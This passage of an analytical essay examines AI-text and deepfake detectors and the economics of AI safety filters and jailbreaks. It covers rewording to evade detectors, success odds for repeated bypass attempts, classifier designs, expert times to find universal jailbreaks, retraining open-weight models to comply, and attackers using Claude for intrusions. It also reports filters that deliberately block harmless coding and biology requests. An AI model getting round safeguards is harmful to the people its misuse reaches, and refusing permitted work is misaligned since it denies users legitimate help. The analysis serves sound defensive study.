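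Schnell notes that the two results are compatible, because one concerns how similar the two kinds of writing are and the other concerns how much evidence a detector has. The reply depends on the samples coming from one source and being reasonably independent, although Chakraborty and colleagues show that dependent samples can also work if there are more of them.

A person's own style can also cause false alarms. If a student naturally uses that turn of phrase in 60% of her sentences, the detector would flag 96% of her 100-sentence essays and would almost certainly flag longer ones. The extra text shows that her writing differs from the average person's, but it doesn't show that a machine wrote it.

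Student essays are hard to check for AI use because a teacher usually has one text of a few hundred words, and the student may have had a different kind of help with the next. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) says that detection gets much worse on short answers and that most detectors struggle with essays that a person and an AI wrote together. News articles are longer, and an editor can check everything a freelancer has submitted, but the freelancer may have written only some of it with AI.

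Detectors are best suited to social media. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account that may be a bot, where the platform can examine hundreds of posts. The platform can also restore an account it wrongly suspended, so it can accept more false alarms than a university can. But a bot's operator can spread the posts over many accounts, which leaves less evidence about each.

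### Commercial text detectors

Early detectors often flagged human writing as AI-written. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61% of the essays. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) still cites this result as evidence that detectors fail, but it is weak evidence about the best detectors of 2026.

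Four studies from 2026 tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme and measured false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT, which were almost certainly written by humans. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues) measured them on abstracts of academic papers from before ChatGPT, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues) used old peer reviews. *Synthetic Sources?* describes a test on 200 human and 200 AI texts of several kinds.

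| Test | False alarms, Pangram | False alarms, GPTZero | AI texts caught, Pangram | AI texts caught, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application essays (Isley and colleagues) | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Abstracts (Karr and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 97% | 84–85% |
| Peer reviews (Saha and colleagues) | 0% | 1% | 98% | 96% |
| Mixed texts (*Synthetic Sources?*) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

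For Karr and colleagues, the last two columns cover abstracts that an AI wrote from the body of a paper.

Some of these zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 200 texts. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 human texts without an error. Saha and colleagues add that the makers may have trained their detectors on the same public reviews. The application essays are the best evidence, because there were thousands of them and they were private.

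Isley and colleagues also found that the risk of a false alarm rises when each person submits several essays. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants. The figure for Pangram was under 1%, or 6% to 12% if its "mixed" label (part human, part AI) also counted as an accusation. The researchers found no sign that international applicants or people who had taken an English test faced more false alarms.

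False-alarm rates vary much more among free detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic texts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and the rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the texts. When Saha and colleagues set its threshold using peer reviews, it flagged only 0.2% of human reviews but caught only 70% of the AI ones. Commercial firms train on very large collections of text, so resources do seem to improve detection.

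Detectors are harder to test on recent writing. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 15% of abstracts from 2023–2025, with rates of 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry, but nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI. A firm could pay people to write under supervision, but their work might not resemble what students write at home.

### Polished text and reworded text

Many institutions let people use AI to correct grammar or improve wording, but not to write for them. To enforce such a rule with a detector, an institution would need one that could measure how much of the work was the author's.

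Saha and colleagues had language models polish human reviews without changing their content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the results as AI-written and GPTZero 3.4%. The conference NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a 3% error rate would mean about 2,250 wrongful accusations. Karr and colleagues gave a model more freedom by asking it to improve the prose of abstracts, and the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results.

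Tests of detectors on AI text reworded to avoid detection have given conflicting results. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a commercial rewording service, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%. In the peer-review study, Pangram still labelled 93% of reworded AI reviews "AI" or "mixed", and GPTZero 87%. An earlier test, *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), found that GPTZero's detection rate for one model's text fell from 94% to 82% or 52%, depending on the kind of rewording.

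The studies used different rewording tools, and Karr and colleagues neither counted "mixed" labels separately nor checked whether the reworded abstracts kept their meaning. But a student who wants to cheat can choose the tool that works best, so the lowest detection figures are probably the most relevant. In Karr and colleagues' experiment, an author who openly used AI to improve a draft was much more likely to be flagged than one who paid to hide it.

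### Images and videos

Detectors of AI-made images and videos do much worse outside the laboratory. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, tested eight of them on videos from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. Accuracy fell for all eight, in one case from 99% on a standard test set to 69%. The videos had captions, stickers and filters that the laboratory videos lacked, and the fakes came from newer software.

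Ordinary editing also causes false alarms. One basic detector that Yang and colleagues studied labeled 27% of real images as fake, and that rose to 39% when the images had heavy skin smoothing, which many people apply to their own pictures. Training detectors on more varied material helped, but somebody has to keep collecting it.

*LAION-Mobile* (2026) describes a test of 12 detectors on 10,000 recent images. Their AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.62, so some detectors did worse than guessing. At thresholds that falsely flagged 1% of real images, none caught more than 3.8% of the AI images.

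Commercial products have done better. On a collection of material that circulated in 2024, the best commercial detector was right 82% of the time and three openly available ones 61% to 69%, according to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025). But with more careful tuning, one of the simple open methods reached 81%, one percentage point behind the best commercial detector.

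Even 82% accuracy would be far too low for screening a platform's uploads. If the detector were equally accurate on real and fake material, and one upload in 1,000 were fake, only about one flag in 220 would be correct.

### The side with more money

It isn't obvious which side is better funded. Universities and platforms have large budgets, but they mostly buy detection from small firms. Students have little money, but they use models that cost developers billions of dollars to build, and they can reword the output cheaply. Sadasivan and colleagues reworded a 300-token passage five times in about 36 seconds, which would cost two cents on a processor that rents for $2 an hour.

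Government funding has not guaranteed better detectors either. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) reports that detectors from an American military research programme did worse on real political deepfakes than those from universities. The programme had ended, and its detectors may no longer have been updated. Detection needs steady spending because each new generator can make an old detector obsolete.

Model developers could improve detection more than anyone else. Watermarks would raise the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text if all the major developers used them. A developer could also store its model's output and search it for a suspicious essay. But in tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated rewording cut the accuracy of such a system from 100% to below 60%. Storing users' conversations also raises privacy problems.

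Developers gain little from detection and could lose customers, as OpenAI's survey on watermarking suggested. OpenAI released a text detector in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later because it was not accurate enough. The company has much more money now, but most of the people hurt by false accusations are not its paying customers.

### Schools, publishers and courts

If tolerance for error decides this contest, we would expect schools to stop treating a flag as proof even as detectors improve, and some already have. Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February 2026, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). The university estimated that the software had wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. That estimate assumes a 1% false-alarm rate, and the rates that Isley and colleagues measured for GPTZero would give 150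 to 450. A third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a "not responsible" finding because the detector was the only evidence.

Turning detectors off does not end false accusations, because teachers still have suspicions. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge whether essays were AI-written. Measured against GPTZero's verdicts, the officers' judgments had an AUROC of 0.70, and GPTZero classified about a third of the essays they suspected as human-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written. A good detector may be fairer than an unstated hunch, because an applicant can at least challenge its result.

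Schools can instead collect evidence beyond the finished text. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism detectors, wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work. This takes staff time, so richer schools have an advantage here. Schools could still use a detector to decide which students to talk to, since a false alarm that leads to a conversation does much less harm than one that leads to a penalty.

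Publishers are in a better position when texts are long. In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions, because Pangram had flagged a large part of each. Pangram checks each passage of a paper separately. If a polished paper had 20 passages, each with an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of ten or more flags would be about one in ten billion. Saha and colleagues caution that an author's style may affect every passage, so the errors may not be independent. The organisers also used authors' declarations and submission patterns. Another conference, ICML, hid instructions in its manuscripts so that an AI model asked to write a review would leave a covert mark in it.

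Courts may have the most trouble with a detector score that has no other evidence behind it. Many civil cases are decided on whether something is more likely than not. If a detector catches 95% of AI-written work and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, a flagged student has an 83% chance of having used AI when 5% of the class did, but only a 49% chance when 1% did. The verdict could then depend on how much of the class used AI, which neither side can prove. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance would be at least 90% in both cases, and the two sides would instead argue about whether that rate holds for this student's kind of writing and whether she had only used AI to polish her own draft.

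## Stopping every attempt or finding one gap: safety filters

Safety filters check a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful requests or answers. Here the developer is the blocker, and the bypassers are users who want an answer it will not give. A developer can accept more false alarms than a university checking for cheating. The university may have to defend an accusation, but the developer doesn't have to justify a refusal, and the user can rephrase the question or go to another company. Safety filters are also far better funded than most barriers. Most bypassers have little money, but there are a great many of them, and people often argue that numbers alone will defeat any filter.

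### The one-gap argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. The developer must stop every harmful request, whoever sends it and however they word it.
2. No filter is perfect, so each attempt has some chance, s, of getting through.
3. Attempts are cheap, so bypassers can make as many as they like.
4. One success gives a bypasser what he wants.
5. Somebody will therefore get through, however much the developer spends.

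Developers agree that no filter is perfect. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses. By the formula that Ebel and Mitra use for independent attempts, someone whose attempts each have a 0.5% chance of success has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 1,000. If the developer cut the success rate per attempt to a tenth, that person would only need about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of getting through.

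The attempts cost little. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, an attempt with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 5.6 cents, so 1,000 attempts cost $56.

But the price of tokens may not be the main burden of an attempt, and one success may not be worth much. Both depend on where the model runs. If it is hosted, meaning it runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every request.

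### How the filters work

Developers first train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, found that this did little on its own. In a random sample of prompts that hired testers had written to attack a protected model, about 16% worked on a model with no safety training and about 14% on one that had it. Adding an input classifier, a separate program that reads each request, cut this to 2%. An output classifier, which reads the answer, cut it to 0.5%, since some requests look innocent until the model responds.

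Checking every message uses computing power. An improved version of the 2025 system added about 24% to the cost of running the model and had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74% on live traffic. At 10 million requests a day, that would be about 174,000 wrong refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares a system of this older kind, with separate input and output classifiers, with three newer designs. The best one starts with a linear probe, which takes numbers that the model has already computed while processing the conversation, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. This costs almost nothing. Only conversations with a suspicious score go on to a larger classifier, which judges the question and answer together. If the larger classifier would add 25% to the computing bill, the probe adds 0.1%, and 5% of conversations go on to the second stage, the whole system adds

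0.1% + 5% × 25% = 1.35%.

These figures are invented, but the real saving was larger. The researchers reported that their system used about one-fortieth of the computing needed to run a full classifier on everything, and that it refused 0.05% of live traffic. Testers also found fewer serious gaps per thousand attempts in it than in any of the other three systems.

With safety filters, reuse helps the developer, who pays once to design a filter and then applies it to every user at little extra cost.

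### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Cybersecurity is harder to filter than most subjects because defenders and criminals ask similar questions. Anthropic sorts these requests into four groups. Its filters for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, aim to block everything in the two riskiest groups. These include writing ransomware and testing a company's defences by breaking in. The filters also block many low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Requests for help with debugging or installing updates are meant to get through, but some don't.

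Anthropic calls the extra blocking a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The reasoning is the same as for detectors of AI-made text, except that here a miss is worse than a false alarm. Suppose one request in 10,000 is truly harmful, the filter catches 95% of those, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The filter then does more good than harm even if it blocks 9.5% of harmless requests.

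Users complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive at its first release, according to The Decoder, and a new filter in July blocked additional harmless coding requests. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% but kept them for subjects such as virology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The next version, Fable 5.1, scored 5.1 points lower on a test of command-line tasks than Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that the filters caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

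Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use. Anthropic says the filters are as robust as before. If so, it has improved the filter rather than just moved the threshold, and money can help with that. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams.

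Developers can also reduce false alarms by checking who their users are. Security firms and biomedical researchers can apply for Mythos, so the filters on Fable can stay strict without shutting those users out entirely. A vetted account is also much harder to replace than an ordinary one.

### Watching the attempts

A failed attempt on a hosted model leaves a record with an account attached. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the developer closes the account after a failed attempt with probability d. The chance that an account succeeds before it closes is

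s / (s + (1 − s)d).

With s = 0.5% and d = 20%, this is about 2.5%, however patient the user is, so a bypasser would need about 41 accounts on average. That would put off most curious users, but not an organisation with 24,000 fraudulent accounts, the number Anthropic says its competitors used to copy Claude's answers. So money can matter here, but by giving rich bypassers an advantage over poor ones.

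Developers first have to notice the attempts. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after replying. The check takes little computation because the conversation is already in the computer's memory. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones. Since June 2026 it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

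The check is not reliable enough to justify closing accounts by itself. If one conversation in 1,000 is potentially harmful, only about one flag in 14 is correct. The 78% also leaves out any conversation the stronger classifier missed, and a bypass that works on the model may distort its rating of the conversation. But a developer can send flagged conversations for closer review. OpenAI handles requests from accounts it considers risky more conservatively, so failed early attempts at a bypass can make later ones less likely to succeed.

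Attempts are therefore not independent, which also helps the bypasser, because he learns from each refusal. The formula doesn't account for this, so it probably understates what a skilled person can do with 41 accounts.

### What one success is worth

Bypasses, commonly called jailbreaks, vary widely in what they unlock. A narrow one produces a particular kind of answer, while a universal one works on a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic's draft scale rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

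The benefit of a bypass depends on what other tools are available. In Anthropic's example, a bypass that led a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same bypass would now score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The first bypass of Fable 5 to cause a public crisis was narrow. The model came out on June 9, and by June 12 the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had used it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. It then found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same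 demonstration.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time, and it restored the model on July 1. The government's testers considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its newest model over a bypass that gave users almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. Someone who bypassed the safeguards only to hurt the company would have considered that a great success.

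When Fable's filters block a request, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 got its answer from this weaker model rather than from Fable itself.

For some harms, one answer may be enough, for instance if it contains the missing step in making a weapon. But breaking into a company's network takes many steps. If an attack needs 20 separate answers and a filter independently lets each through half the time, the chance of getting all 20 is about one in a million. The developer then has to block only one answer to stop the attack. The attacker can improve these odds by retrying, doing some steps with another model, or finding a single bypass that works for every step.

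Real attackers have managed long operations. Zhang and colleagues note that in 2025 suspected state-backed attackers used Claude to attempt intrusions at about 30 organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation, before Anthropic stopped them. Since then, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers have run similar campaigns.

### How long expert testers need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal bypass. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says they found one for every system they tested, but some systems took far longer than others. AISI researcher Davies (2025) gave these approximate times in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

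| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | 7 hours |
| Most harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Latest models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The UK government described the change between model generations as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Davies attributes such gains to companies' deliberate work on a few kinds of misuse. More capable models were not much harder to bypass, since scores on general ability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

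The gap between biological and other requests is the most useful of these comparisons for judging whether money decides the contest, because protection varied 30-fold even though the developer's budget was the same. As in Tullock's model, the result seems to depend on what each side puts in, and developers put most of their effort into the requests they fear most.

Newer models have continued to improve, although the measurements differ. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used bypass methods, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, the average number needed for one success would rise from about 2.4 to about 12, not counting any separate classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 called breaking its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". By the end of June nobody had reported a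 universal bypass of Fable 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity bypass.

Developers wrote most of those assessments about their own products, and outsiders have sometimes had more success bypassing the filters. AISI's experts found a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to find universal bypasses in the best-defended systems, which may let people replace some expert time with computing power.

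Seven hours is short compared with the time a developer may take to respond. Suppose a bypasser needs seven hours to find each new method, and each works for 18 days, about the time between the order against Fable 5 and the announcement of its new classifier. He would have a working method 98% of the time. To lock him out 90% of the time, the developer would have to fix each gap within 47 minutes of its first use. This assumes each gap is as easy to find as the last, which is probably too pessimistic, but quick repairs alone are unlikely to stop an expert.

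Repairs work much better against everyone else. Most people who want a blocked answer rely on published methods, which the developer can read too. The more widely a method is shared, the sooner the developer learns of it, and one fix then stops everyone using it. Anthropic also invites security researchers to report bypasses. By contrast, publishing a way to defeat watermarks or copy protection made it useful to more people, because nobody could repair the files already in circulation.

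### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights (its parameters) so that people can run it on their own computers. The developer then can't see attempts to bypass its safeguards, close accounts, switch to a weaker model, suspend the service or make anyone install an update. Users can also leave out separate classifiers. Like an artist who has posted a picture, the developer can't change the protection on copies people already have, so whatever it built into the model has to withstand every later method of attack.

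Davies found open-weight models about 15 times as easy to bypass as hosted ones. Training an open-weight model to refuse offers little lasting protection, because users can retrain it to comply. Only one person has to succeed, since they can publish the altered model for others to download.

Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model has less to reveal. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much training as models with other built-in protections withstood. Filtering did not reduce their ordinary abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering does not help when a bypasser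 already has the right documents.

AISI was more cautious in October 2026 about open-weight models for designing proteins. Filtering their training data worked with little collateral damage, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The evidence therefore supports measuring these safeguards by the data and training needed to undo them. They have no fixed lifespan, because someone with more specialist data or patience can go further than the researchers did.

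A developer that plans to publish a model can prepare for this by assuming the safeguards will fail. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that the altered models would not greatly increase the risk already posed by available models. Anthropic's scale applies the same test to a bypass, but OpenAI had to make its assessment before release.

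Downloadable models also limit how long a filter on a hosted model is useful. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cybersecurity abilities of leading hosted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even a perfect filter on a hosted model would therefore keep a given ability from determined users for only about half a year, unless the developers of downloadable models found lasting safeguards.

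Half a year can be valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the stronger model first. Pogorelec quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, who said the company found flaws roughly twice as fast with Mythos 5.2 as with the previous version. Once Mozilla has fixed a flaw and users have updated their browsers, a criminal gains little from a model that can find it. Fewer such fixes are available in biology, because developing a vaccine or stockpiling a treatment usually takes much longer than updating a browser.
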